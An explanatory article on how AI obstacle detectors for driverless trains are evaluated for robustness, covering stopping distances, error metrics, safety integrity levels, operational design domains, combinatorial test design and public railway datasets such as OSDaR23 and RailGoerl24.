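# Robustness testing of AI obstacle detection on railways

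## What an obstacle detector on a train has to do

Obstacle detection on a train is the automatic recognition of people, vehicles, trees and debris that are in the train's path or about to enter it. On main lines, a driver normally looks for these obstacles by eye. Companies that want to run trains on ordinary track without a driver need a perception system, which uses sensors and software to identify what is on and beside the track ahead. The software usually includes trained models, which learn to recognise a person or a car from large numbers of labelled examples. Such a model can perform well on images like its examples but badly in fog. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions or inputs change, and engineers have to test it before anyone can sensibly approve a train that relies on automatic obstacle detection.

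### Grades of automation

The international standard IEC 62267 sorts railway automation into grades of automation (GoA), according to which tasks pass from staff to technical systems. Jäger and Meirich (2018), in *Automatisierung Bahn*, a set of slides from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), set out the division like this:

| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the route and keeping trains apart | system | system | system | system |
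| Keeping to a safe speed | staff | system | system | system |
| Driving and braking | staff | system | system | system |
| Avoiding collisions with objects and people | staff | staff | system | system |
| Safe boarding and alighting | staff | staff | staff or system | system |
| Bringing trains into service and stabling them | staff | staff | staff | system |

At GoA2 a computer drives and brakes the train, but a driver in the cab still watches the track. GoA3 removes the driver and keeps an attendant on board. GoA4 needs no staff on board, even to respond to events. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper on a dataset from the rail test centre in Görlitz, identifies monitoring the danger zone ahead as the hardest of the driver's tasks to automate and the one that impedes the step to GoA3.

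DLR notes that driverless GoA4 trains have long run in closed systems such as the Nuremberg U-Bahn. These trains do not need cameras that recognise people, because tunnels, fences and guarded platform edges keep people and vehicles away from the track. The signalling system establishes that no other train occupies the next stretch, and in a closed system the operator can treat that stretch as clear.

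On an open line, the same signal shows only that there is no other train. Cars use level crossings, people walk onto unfenced track, and trees fall onto the line. *RailGoerl24* makes the same contrast with metros, and *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes objects ranging from natural debris to metal parts and living beings. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) attributes 61% of railway accidents to intrusions onto the track and 24% to level crossings. Railways are nonetheless ordering GoA4 trains for open systems. The Danish state railway DSB has ordered 226 for the Copenhagen S-Bane, but they are not yet in service. Stadler (2026), one of the two manufacturers, values the contract at around three billion euros.

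### From sensor to brake

No single sensor covers the whole task. A colour camera records fine detail, but it needs light and doesn't measure distance directly. A long-wave infrared camera registers heat, so a warm body stands out at night. Lidar times reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. Radar works similarly with radio waves, which get through fog and rain much better than light but give a coarser picture. Ultrasonic sensors cover the few metres directly in front of the train.

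Software aligns these recordings in time and space and feeds them to a trained model. The model marks each region where it detects an object and gives it a class, such as "person", and a confidence score. The system passes on only the detections that score above a threshold that developers set.

A German research project on driverless regional trains, safe.trAIn (2025), assumes that with current technology only machine learning can do obstacle detection. That seems right for detecting distant objects and for telling a person from a bush. The assumption is less obviously right close to the train, where a dense cluster of lidar points inside the clearance gauge (the space around the track that must be free for a train to pass) is an obstacle whatever the object is.

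After detecting an object, the system has to decide how to respond. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the handbook of a German research project on driverless trains, describes the steps involved. The system compares each object with a digital map so that it does not mistake a fixed part of the railway for an obstacle. A separate processing module then assesses the situation and decides whether to sound the horn, apply the brakes or inform the control centre. Errors can occur at any of these steps. For example, if the train's estimate of its own position is off by a few metres, the system may place a person on the wrong track even if the detector works perfectly.

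### How far ahead the system has to see

A train braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels a distance of v²/(2a). At an illustrative deceleration of 0.7 m/s², it needs 88 m to stop from 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and about 1,410 m from 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), which is 16 times the distance for four times the speed. These distances exclude reaction time, and each second between the first usable image and the moment the brakes take hold adds 11 m at the lower speed and 44 m at the higher one. A 1% descent reduces the deceleration by almost 0.1 m/s², which makes the stopping distance from 160 km/h about 1,640 m.

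*LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection* gives braking distances of up to 1,000 m for trains, against a typical 70 m for cars, and a lidar range of 250 to 500 m. A train with constant deceleration a can stop within the lidar range d from a speed of up to v = √(2ad), ignoring reaction time. At a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², this is 67 km/h for a range of 250 m and 95 km/h for 500 m. At higher speeds, the cameras have to detect the obstacle before it comes within lidar range.

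How much a camera has to work with follows from similar triangles. An object of height H at distance D appears f × H / D pixels tall, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. With f at 5,000 pixels, again an illustrative value, a person 1.7 m tall at 1,000 m is 8.5 pixels high and a box of 0.5 m is 2.5 pixels high. At the stopping distances above, the sizes are these:

| Speed | Stopping distance at 0.7 m/s² | Person, 1.7 m | Box, 0.5 m |
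|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 96 pixels | 28 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 551 m | 15 pixels | 4.5 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | 6 pixels | 1.8 pixels |

The system must find the person and also decide whether the person is on the track or next to it. At 1,000 m the two rails of a standard-gauge track are about 7 pixels apart, so an error of one pixel sideways is an error of 20 cm. A longer lens helps but narrows the view. With f at 50,000 pixels, the person at 1,000 m grows to 85 pixels, but an image 4,000 pixels wide spans less than 5 degrees instead of 44. On a curve of 2,000 m radius, the track one kilometre ahead lies roughly 250 m to the side, well outside that view unless the camera turns.

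Human drivers often cannot stop short of an obstacle either, because on a main line the signals and the speed limit govern how fast they go, with little regard to how far they can see. A train at 160 km/h that starts to brake 500 m from an obstacle still hits it at about 129 km/h. Stopping in time is therefore a stricter target than matching a driver. German developers have set themselves the target of matching a driver. In Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* (2025), the project manager for perception asks for sensors and algorithms at least as capable as a train driver. Nobody knows very precisely how capable drivers are. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, found few published measurements and added 711 from controlled experiments, recording reaction time and distance to the obstacle at different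 speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts.

### Misses, false alarms and average precision

The miss rate is the share of real obstacles that the system fails to report in time. Whether a report is in time depends on the train's speed, since a report at 300 m is early for a train at 40 km/h and far too late for one at 160 km/h. A false alarm is a report of an obstacle where the path is clear. Lowering the detection threshold makes the system report more faint objects but also more shadows, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it has the opposite effect.

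Most research papers report a third number, average precision (AP). Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Researchers plot precision against recall as they move the threshold from strict to lenient, and AP is the area under that curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. A report counts as right if the model's box overlaps enough with a human annotator's, often by at least half of their combined area.

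AP is useful for comparing two detectors on the same images, but it is a poor guide to whether either is suitable for use on a train. It averages over many thresholds, while a detector in service runs at one. In its plain form, it also counts a person detected at 50 m the same as one detected at 900 m, and it does not include speed or braking. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) argues for a measure specific to main-line rail that would help predict the number of accidents under stated operating conditions. Its author knew of no earlier proposal for such a measure for obstacle detection.

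If a detector has a single threshold, setting it very low so that the train brakes whenever in doubt can cause frequent false alarms, because the detector checks so many images. A detector that checks ten images a second and raises a false alarm on one in ten thousand images of clear track would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour. Each could bring a train travelling at 160 km/h to a halt over more than a minute of braking, perhaps with standing passengers on board. At GoA4 there may be nobody on the train to inspect the track, so staff elsewhere have to decide whether it can move again while the trains behind it wait. Developers can require several detections in a row before the train brakes, which removes many false alarms, but at that speed the train travels 22 m during a half-second delay.

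Regulators may want to limit both missed obstacles and false alarms. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of detectors for places where roads cross the railway, cites Swedish draft rules under which a system must reliably detect an object the size of a human and disregard paper debris and accumulated snow. Such a rule defines what counts as an obstacle before any errors are counted. The conflict between the two errors also eases a little if the train can sound its horn as well as brake. Sounding the horn for a doubtful shape beside the track does almost no harm, so a train can warn on weaker evidence than it needs to brake.

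### Robustness and generalisation

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, uses the ISO 24029 standard's definition of robustness, an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". For railways, the paper includes lighting and weather among those circumstances. It also notes that the AI literature uses the word more narrowly and distinguishes robustness from generalisation.

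Generalisation is the ability of a model to perform well on data it has not seen. A detector trained on recordings from one region generalises if it also finds people on a line in another, with different masts, vegetation and platforms. Robustness in the narrow sense belongs to one input at a time. Take a single image x and a set of permitted changes to it; the model is robust at x if none of those changes alters its output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the formal version. A certificate of size c for the image x is a guarantee that

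f(x) = f(x + δ) for every change δ smaller than c,

where f(x) is the model's output. Mathematical methods can supply such a certificate, which is a lower bound on the model's true robustness at that image. A deliberate attack that changes the output supplies an upper bound, since robustness cannot extend beyond the size of a change that has already fooled the model.

A detector can have either property without the other. It may find people on lines it has never seen and still miss them when a few drops of water sit on the lens. It may also be perfectly robust on an image in which it misses a person, because it still misses that person under every permitted change. A test that only checks whether the output stays the same would give this detector full marks, so robustness results mean little without the miss rate on the unchanged images. The formal guarantee covers only small changes, so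 it offers no assurance about fog, which alters nearly every pixel in an image, often by a large amount. Rail tests therefore mostly have to compare error rates before and after a realistic change, which measures robustness in the broader ISO sense.

### Safety integrity levels

Railway safety engineers set a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for a function, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that they accept. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four classes, each tied to a range of these rates. The first two columns below follow the table in Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. The third converts the rates into the average time between dangerous failures in continuous operation.

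| SIL | THR per hour and per function | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ ≤ THR < 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes) and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3. The Alstom paper, which takes this example from older work, compares the failure rates these levels allow with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for and concludes that the models fall short.

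The gap between the accuracy and the hazard rate is real, though they are in different units. Accuracy is measured as a share of images or objects, while a hazard rate is the number of hazardous events per hour. The hazard rate also depends on how often obstacles appear and how many chances the system has to see each one before the train arrives. A detector that misses 1% of people may be involved in fewer accidents on a line where people rarely cross than a better detector on a line where people cross every day. Even so, proving a rate in the SIL 1 band by test running alone would take hundreds of thousands of hours.

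### Where deployment stands

The most advanced recent demonstration in Germany comes from AutomatedTrain, a project of nine partners that ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with around 42 million euros of federal funding. The project covered stabling moves, the short trips between a siding and the platform where a train starts or ends its service. Siemens Mobility equipped one of its Mireo regional trains for these trips, and the partners presented the project in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026. Siemens' announcement, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, describes a train that receives a command, runs self-tests, travels without a driver from the depot to its starting station, and detects and reacts to obstacles on the way.

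The sensor set that Digitale Schiene Deutschland described in March 2025 had six lidars, seven colour cameras, three radars, eight ultrasonic sensors and two infrared cameras. That is a lot of equipment for a top speed of 40 km/h, because on the figures above the train can stop from that speed within 88 m, well inside lidar range.

According to the project's handbook, Siemens Mobility tested in a protected environment, at no more than 40 km/h, on track with the European Train Control System (ETCS), and with a safety driver on board. AFP reported, in an article carried by Boursorama, that less than 2% of the German network had ETCS in 2025. Marc Ludwig, who heads rail infrastructure at Siemens Mobility, said the project shows that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible, but the test conditions make the result narrower than that. The second train, a Stuttgart S-Bahn unit with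 a detection system from Bosch, did run on a public network, but only in shadow mode, in which the detector processes sensor data and has no control over the train.

Neither the announcement nor the handbook reports a miss rate, a count of false alarms, or how the detector performed in rain or darkness. The demonstration is good evidence that the chain from sensor to brake works as a whole on a moving train, but it does not show how often the chain fails. The handbook records work towards approval, including an assessment by the independent assessor TÜV Süd and a project framework for the first five phases of the railway safety standard EN 50126. Those phases run from the concept to the division of requirements among subsystems, and validation and acceptance come later. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, recalls an earlier trip from yard to platform,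 a 2023 trial in which the manufacturer CAF and the Dutch operator NS ran a train without passengers to Groningen station.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write in the same year that railways apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, and they name an obstacle on the rails as a case where it is not used. Siemens' train seems to contradict this, since it brakes for obstacles by itself. The explanation is probably that it has a safety driver, who could step in if the detector missed something. Without the driver, the detector would be a safety-critical function and would have to meet a tolerable hazard rate.

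## Turning railway conditions into a list of tests

Developers write down the places, conditions and situations in which an obstacle detector should work, and derive their tests from that description, because they cannot list every possible condition, let alone test it. The description is called the system's operational design domain (ODD). For example, the ODD of a train for a shunting yard might allow speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight and no more than moderate rain. Outside those limits, the train has to stop, slow down or hand over to a person, and the test results no longer apply.

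### How to describe a railway

*A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts ISO 34503, a standard for road vehicles, to railways. It divides an operational design domain (ODD) into four parts. Scenery is everything fixed, such as tracks, switches, stations and level crossings. Environmental conditions are weather, dust and spray, light, and radio and positioning links. Dynamic elements are the train itself and anything else that moves, such as people, animals and other trains. Operational conditions, which the road standard lacks, are the train's tasks, such as shunting or carrying passengers.

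For weather and light, they give classes with numerical limits:

| Condition | Classes |
|---|---|
| Rain, mm per hour | light (under 2.5), moderate (2.5 to 7.6), heavy (7.6 to 50), violent (50 to 100), cloudburst (over 100) |
| Snowfall, by visibility | light (over 1 km), moderate (0.5 to 1 km), heavy (under 0.5 km) |
| Temperature, °C | freezing cold (under −10), cold (−10 to 5), moderate (5 to 20), warm (20 to 35), hot (over 35) |
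| Natural light, lux | day (over 2,000), twilight, night (under 1) |

The limits in an ODD often depend on each other. Heavy snowfall means visibility below 500 m, but a train at 100 km/h needs 551 m to stop at the deceleration of 0.7 m/s² used above. If the train is supposed to stop for obstacles its cameras detect, the ODD must lower the speed limit as visibility falls. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon leave combinations of weather out of their taxonomy but say that developers must consider them in testing.

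An ODD also needs a rule for conditions that it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), a paper on road vehicles, calls a definition permissive if it includes everything it doesn't explicitly exclude, and restrictive if it includes only what it lists. The Karlsruhe taxonomy is permissive about zones, so an ODD that includes a type of line also includes everything normally found on that line. This saves a lot of writing, but a restrictive definition seems safer for obstacle detection. For example, some railways paint their rails white to keep them cool. If whoever writes a permissive ODD forgets to exclude white rails, the train may run on them even though nobody has tested its obstacle detection there.

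Germany has had a published specification since May 2025. DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), also known as DIN DKE SPEC 99004, comes from the German standards institute and grew out of the safe.trAIn project. Its taxonomy has three main headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. It also sets out a life cycle, which DIN numbers from phase 0, an overview, to phase 10:

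1. Operational concept
2. System definition and operational context
3. Risk analysis and evaluation
4. System requirements
5. ODD architecture, which covers the choice of attributes and the reduction of the ODD
6. Software and hardware requirements
7. Design and implementation, with strategies for balancing data, testing, operation, monitoring and deployment
8. Validation
9. Deployment
10. Operation and monitoring

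In this order, developers analyse risks and settle the ODD before they plan the tests. Otherwise they could be tempted to set the ODD's limits to match what the detector already does well.

Obstacle detection is one of the specification's three worked use cases, but DIN explicitly excludes requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. It also excludes ODDs for individual routes and methods for assessing an ODD. The specification therefore gives developers a common vocabulary and a sequence of work, but the railway and whoever approves the train still decide whether a particular line needs detection in, for example, heavy snow at night.

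### From conditions to test cases

To turn an ODD into tests, a tester chooses the parameters that are likely to matter, divides each into a few ranges, combines the ranges and sets a pass criterion for each case. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows the first steps for automatic trains. He describes a track as a chain of segments, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. A choice of classes, such as "short, very curved, left", is an abstract test case. Drawing a specific length and radius from those ranges produces a concrete test case that a simulator can run. Digitale Schiene Deutschland takes a similar approach in its digital twin of the Hamburg and Berlin networks, where engineers describe a scenario by parameters and software fills in the details.

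Wiesbrock proposes splitting each class of conditions until the detector is likely to fail equally often everywhere in it. For example, the class "heavy rain" runs from 7.6 to 50 mm per hour. If a detector works at 10 mm per hour but not at 40, a single test in that class could give either result. He concedes that testers can hardly do this splitting systematically with realistic resources. They also can't know the failure rates before testing, so the first set of ranges is always partly a guess.

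Suppose a tester wants to check a train that runs at 40 km/h and chooses five parameters with four values each. Light can be day, low sun, twilight or night. Precipitation can be none, light rain, heavy rain or snow. The track can be straight, curved, a junction or a level crossing, and the obstacle can be a person, a car, a fallen tree or a box 0.5 m high. It comes into view at 100, 150, 200 or 300 m. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. These 16 tests contain every pair of values:

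| Test | Light | Precipitation | Track | Obstacle | Comes into view at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | straight | person | 100 m |
| 2 | day | light rain | curve | tree | 300 m |
| 3 | day | heavy rain | junction | box | 150 m |
| 4 | day | snow | level crossing | car | 200 m |
| 5 | low sun | none | curve | car | 150 m |
| 6 | low sun | light rain | straight | box | 200 m |
| 7 | low sun | heavy rain | level crossing | tree | 100 m |
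| 8 | low sun | snow | junction | person | 300 m |
| 9 | twilight | none | junction | tree | 200 m |
| 10 | twilight | light rain | level crossing | person | 150 m |
| 11 | twilight | heavy rain | straight | car | 300 m |
| 12 | twilight | snow | curve | box | 100 m |
| 13 | night | none | level crossing | box | 300 m |
| 14 | night | light rain | junction | car | 100 m |
| 15 | night | heavy rain | curve | person | 200 m |
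| 16 | night | snow | straight | tree | 150 m |

Five parameters with four values each form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test covers ten of these combinations, one from each pair, so 16 tests can cover all 160 if no combination appears twice. Fewer tests aren't enough, because light and precipitation alone have 16 combinations and each test covers only one of them.

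It's better to judge the detector by when it first makes a stable report of an obstacle, and to test separately whether the train stops before reaching it. The train needs 88 m to stop from 40 km/h. If an obstacle comes into view at 300 m, that leaves 19 seconds for detection and brake build-up, so the detector could miss a person for most of that time and the train would still stop before reaching them. If the obstacle comes into view at 100 m, only about one second is left, and on slippery rails the train might hit it even if the detector reported it at once.

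Each test in the table contains an obstacle, so none of them measures false alarms on a clear track. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) included false alarms in their criteria for a simulated shunting locomotive, which had to stop for an obstacle on its own track but continue past one on the neighbouring track.

### What pairwise tests miss

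A detector might miss a box only at night in heavy rain. Test 3 has a box in heavy rain, but by day. Test 13 has a box at night, but in dry weather. Test 15 has heavy rain at night, but with a person instead of a box. The detector would pass all three, so the tests would cover every pair of these conditions without revealing the failure.

The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values in this example, or a quarter. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes at least 256. Each minimum can be achieved with a well-built list. Pairwise testing is therefore a reasonable first pass only if most failures are caused by one condition or two together. Running a test only once can also leave a failure undetected. If the detector misses the person in test 15 on one approach in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single run.

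Road research offers some evidence on how conditions combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. It used three values for each of five variables (cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun) and combined them with four levels of sign obstruction, from none to high, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios had more extreme weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign.

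Five object detectors processed the images, each giving a confidence between 0 and 1 that it had found a stop sign. The researchers took the average as the result and the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. If three detectors give 0.9 and two give 0, the average is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The car needed 25.55 m to stop on a dry road, so a scenario counted as safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign and did not drop below 0.75 afterwards.

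In one scenario from the second set, a tree partly covers the sign under full cloud, with maximum rain, 57% fog density and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. The average confidence was about 0.70 at the stopping distance. It rose above 0.75 at 19.55 m, dropped again, and settled at a high value only about 8 m from the sign. The detectors disagreed widely for almost the whole approach. The test was also lenient, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance despite the rain. Their formula gives 50.7 m for a wet road.

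This case shows that a detector can fail when several bad conditions coincide, but not how many of them were necessary, because the paper presents no run with the same tree in clear weather. Its other cases suggest that hiding the sign was the main cause. With a parked ambulance partly in front of the sign in clear weather, the average confidence was practically zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m. With the same ambulance plus cloud, rain, fog and darkness, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 m. The added conditions shortened the distance by about two metres, but the ambulance alone had already made the approach unsafe.

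Disagreement between detectors is a useful measure because it doesn't require labelled images. It shows where to look for failures, but it can't replace a miss rate, because detectors can all miss the same object. In a drive with a real car at 40 km/h, a person stood partly in front of the sign, and all five detectors missed the sign until the car reached the stopping distance. They were all trained on the same public image dataset, so they may well fail in the same situations.

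The findings may not fully apply to trains, since the study used only cameras and a single kind of object at short range. But railway tests face the same rapid growth in the number of combinations. A sixth weather parameter with three values would have tripled the study's 972 scenarios to 2,916, and Vassilev and colleagues call their decision to test every combination a fundamental limitation. They suggest instead sampling combinations at random or starting a search from scenarios in which the detectors disagreed.

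### Where rare cases come from

An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which a system may fail. A grid of parameters can produce rare combinations, but only of values that somebody thought to include.

Accident and near-miss records are a natural starting point. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon give accidents their own heading, which covers derailed vehicles, fire, smoke, fallen trees, overhead lines hanging down, and stray bicycles and e-scooters. Because these records come from trains with human drivers, they contain few of the situations that a driver handles without thinking but a trained model might mishandle, such as passing a puddle that reflects a person on the platform.

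Structured checklists can fill some of these gaps. In 2015 Oliver Zendel and colleagues published CV-HAZOP, a computer vision version of the hazard and operability study that chemical engineers use to find how a plant could go wrong. The analyst applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "part of" to everything that shapes an image, including light sources, the air, the objects and the camera. On a railway, "more" applied to a light source could suggest the headlights of an oncoming train, and "part of" applied to an object could suggest a person half hidden by a mast. The method is thorough and rather laborious, and it doesn't show how often any of these situations occurs.

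Train drivers know local details that no general checklist contains, such as where people take a short cut across the line or which curve faces the evening sun. Testers have to ask them, because little of this is in the rulebook. *Knowledge-Based Approach to Generate Scenarios for Testing* also argues that rail tests need knowledge sources beyond those of the car industry, because regulations, physical conditions and tasks differ between rail and road.

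Failures in operation are the only source that reflects the weaknesses of the detector itself. A train in shadow mode, like the one in Stuttgart, can collect them without putting anyone at risk. If developers retrain the model on a scene it failed, passing that scene afterwards proves very little, so they need to test it on new variations. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that retraining a model because conditions have changed also means revising the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

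No list of named objects can be complete, as Schäfer and Cichon argue, and this limits all these sources. They test with plain cubes of different sizes instead, because a train has to stop for anything large enough in its path. This works best for a detector that only checks whether lidar points lie inside the clearance gauge. A camera model trained to recognise people may respond differently to a cube and to a person lying down. Cubes with edges of 0.5 m or more also don't represent a hanging overhead wire, which the Karlsruhe taxonomy includes. A sensible list would vary size, shape, material, temperature and movement, and keep people as a separate case because missing them matters most.

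### Three meanings of coverage

When developers say that their tests cover the ODD, they may mean that the tests include the parameter values. The 16 tests above cover 100% of single values, 100% of pairs, 25% of triples and 1.6% of full combinations, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer says what was counted. These figures also don't reflect how often each situation occurs. For example, a quarter of the tests have snow, which is far more than most lines see in a year.

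Coverage can also mean that the tests include situations in proportion to how often a train will meet them. Wiesbrock considers this essential for any claim about accuracy. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so a tester who uses mostly cats measures 94% accuracy and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. He therefore attaches a probability to each class of situation. A full table for the five parameters above would need 1,023 independent probabilities, but specifying how often each value occurs takes only 15. In his method, the modeller supplies those frequencies and describes how the parameters depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers can also re-weight old results to match these frequencies.

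Wiesbrock's criticism of combinatorial testing is fair when someone presents the pass rate on such a list as the detector's performance. It has less force when the aim is to find failures, because a representative sample contains hardly any of the rare scenes testers most want to see. A good average can also hide poor performance on one group, so testers have to check such groups separately. In another of his examples, a detector misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. With equal numbers of both, the average roughly meets a limit of 10⁻⁸, although the rate for people with dark skin is twice that.

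The most important coverage measure for safety is the share of the detector's failures that the tests have found, but nobody can calculate it because the total number of failures is unknown. Some researchers instead measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors but says that they don't prove the system valid. Tests can activate every neuron in a network that still misses the person. In practice, the list of tests is too short as long as new tests keep revealing new kinds of failure, however many pairs it covers.

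## Recorded and staged scenes as test material

To test a detector, testers need recordings of each situation on their test list, with correct labels for the objects in view and their positions. Developers get recordings by fitting sensors to trains, collecting videos filmed from the driver's cab, and staging hazards on closed track. Annotators then add the labels, usually by drawing a box around each object.

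### From recording to answer

*OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023) describes what was probably the first public railway dataset to combine several kinds of sensor. Deutsche Bahn recorded it in Hamburg in September 2021 with a track maintenance vehicle that carried six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, six lidars and a radar. Each multi-sensor frame contains nine camera images, a radar image and a merged lidar point cloud, all from the same instant. The 1,534 annotated frames therefore hold 16,874 individual recordings but cover only about two and a half minutes at ten frames a second.

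Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, has a larger dataset that developers can request. Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues (2026) report in *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* that it contains over 7 million annotations from 88 minutes of recordings, made on the same type of maintenance vehicle and a Hamburg commuter train. Annotators first drew three-dimensional boxes in the lidar point clouds. Software then projected the boxes onto the camera and radar images, and annotators corrected any errors. Finally, DB InfraGO reviewed a random 5% of the data.

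Starting from the lidar saves a lot of work, but this method is weakest at long range. A person beyond lidar range has no box to project, so an annotator has to notice them in the camera image. If nobody does, a detector that finds this person is marked down for a false alarm. For the Görlitz dataset, an algorithm drew the first boxes, which saved up to 60% of the manual work according to *RailGoerl24*. This approach carries a similar risk, because people who correct a draft may overlook a faint figure that the algorithm missed.

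Cab videos are a cheaper source and come from many more places. RailSem19, a 2019 dataset, has 8,500 images from 530 videos filmed in 38 countries. It has no lidar data and therefore no measured distances. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, note that apart from the rails, annotators outlined only a few objects in each image. RailSem19 also has masks that assign every pixel to a class such as "person", but these don't separate one person from the next. Testers therefore can't use RailSem19 to count how many people a detector missed.

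### Why dangerous scenes are hard to record

Recordings from trains in ordinary service show many passengers on platforms but hardly anyone on the track. Researchers can't wait for someone to step in front of a train or ask anyone to do so.

RailGoerl24 partly solves this problem with footage filmed at the rail test centre in Görlitz on 24 April 2024. It shows amateur actors on and beside the track, filmed from a locomotive that always moved away from them. The actors ranged from children to elderly people, with and without warning jackets. Some lay on the rails, and one wore a kangaroo costume.

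The direction of travel hardly affects a detector that processes each image separately, but it matters a great deal for one that combines successive images, because the people shrink as the video runs when they should grow. Playing the video backwards would correct this, but the actors would then walk backwards. *RailGoerl24* therefore rules out using the set to test such a detector for a train moving forwards. An unheated dummy would let the train drive towards the obstacle, but it doesn't walk and would look wrong in infrared images.

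The actors also agreed to appear with their faces unaltered. In OSDaR23, the publishers blurred faces and number plates to protect privacy. A model trained on such images can learn to detect the blur instead of the person, and would then score well on blurred test images but worse on a real railway. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

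The Görlitz camera limits the set to testing trains in yards or on slow lines, not at main-line speed. It has a field of view of 85.7 degrees and images 1,920 pixels wide, which implies a focal length of roughly 1,035 pixels. A person 1.7 m tall is then 20 pixels high at 88 m, the stopping distance from 40 km/h used above, but only about 3 pixels high at 551 m, the stopping distance from 100 km/h.

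Other hazards remain almost entirely unrecorded. *D7.6* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) presents an open dataset from the EU-funded project R2DATO with eight real scenes from Germany and France, including a station at night, raindrops on the lens and reflections from wet surfaces. The only obstacles placed on the track (a van, a trolley, a rock and pallets) are simulated, because the project considered such scenes too dangerous or too rare to record in real traffic. Other researchers have inserted virtual obstacles into the real footage of OSDaR23.

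Germany is now paying for real recordings of dangerous situations. In a contract notice, Eisenbahn-Bundesamt's *Forschungsprojekt* (2026), the Federal Railway Authority asks for annotated camera, radar and lidar sequences, which it will publish under a free licence. It says the contractor can't record these situations in regular operation and has to find a safe way to record each one. The contract, awarded in June 2026, is worth about €1.16 million and should take 30 months, so the data may not arrive before the end of 2028.

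### What the main sets contain

The table draws on Bätz and colleagues' overview of public datasets and the papers on OSDaR23 and RailGoerl24. "Not listed" means that none of these sources gives the condition.

| Set | Place or source | Size | Light, weather and season | Train movement | Staged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | cab videos, 38 countries | 8,500 images | varied, no breakdown | single images | none |
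| OSDaR23 | Hamburg | 1,534 multi-sensor frames in 45 clips | September; light and weather not listed | about 10 km/h on average | yes, including flames and smoke |
| RailGoerl24 | one test centre | 12,205 images in 61 clips | one April day, no night; weather not listed | away from the actors | people and bicycles |
| OSDaR26 | stations, urban, suburban and rural lines | 15,646 multi-sensor frames in 77 clips | not listed | not listed | yes, types not listed |
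| RAIL-BENCH | both OSDaR sets, unpublished recordings and YouTube | 2,500 images | varied, no breakdown | single images | yes, types not listed |

Going by the total distance that Bätz and colleagues give, the OSDaR23 vehicle covered 426 m in 154 seconds, an average of about 10 km/h. OSDaR26, from largely the same team, is about ten times as large and includes rural lines. At least some of the newer footage is also faster. For a separate test of how well software tracks the train's own motion, Bätz and colleagues chose 50 daylight clips from OSDaR26 and related recordings, excluding those in which the train averaged less than 2 m/s. These clips cover 11.73 km in 16.39 minutes, an average of 43 km/h, which is still far below the 160 km/h of a fast main line.

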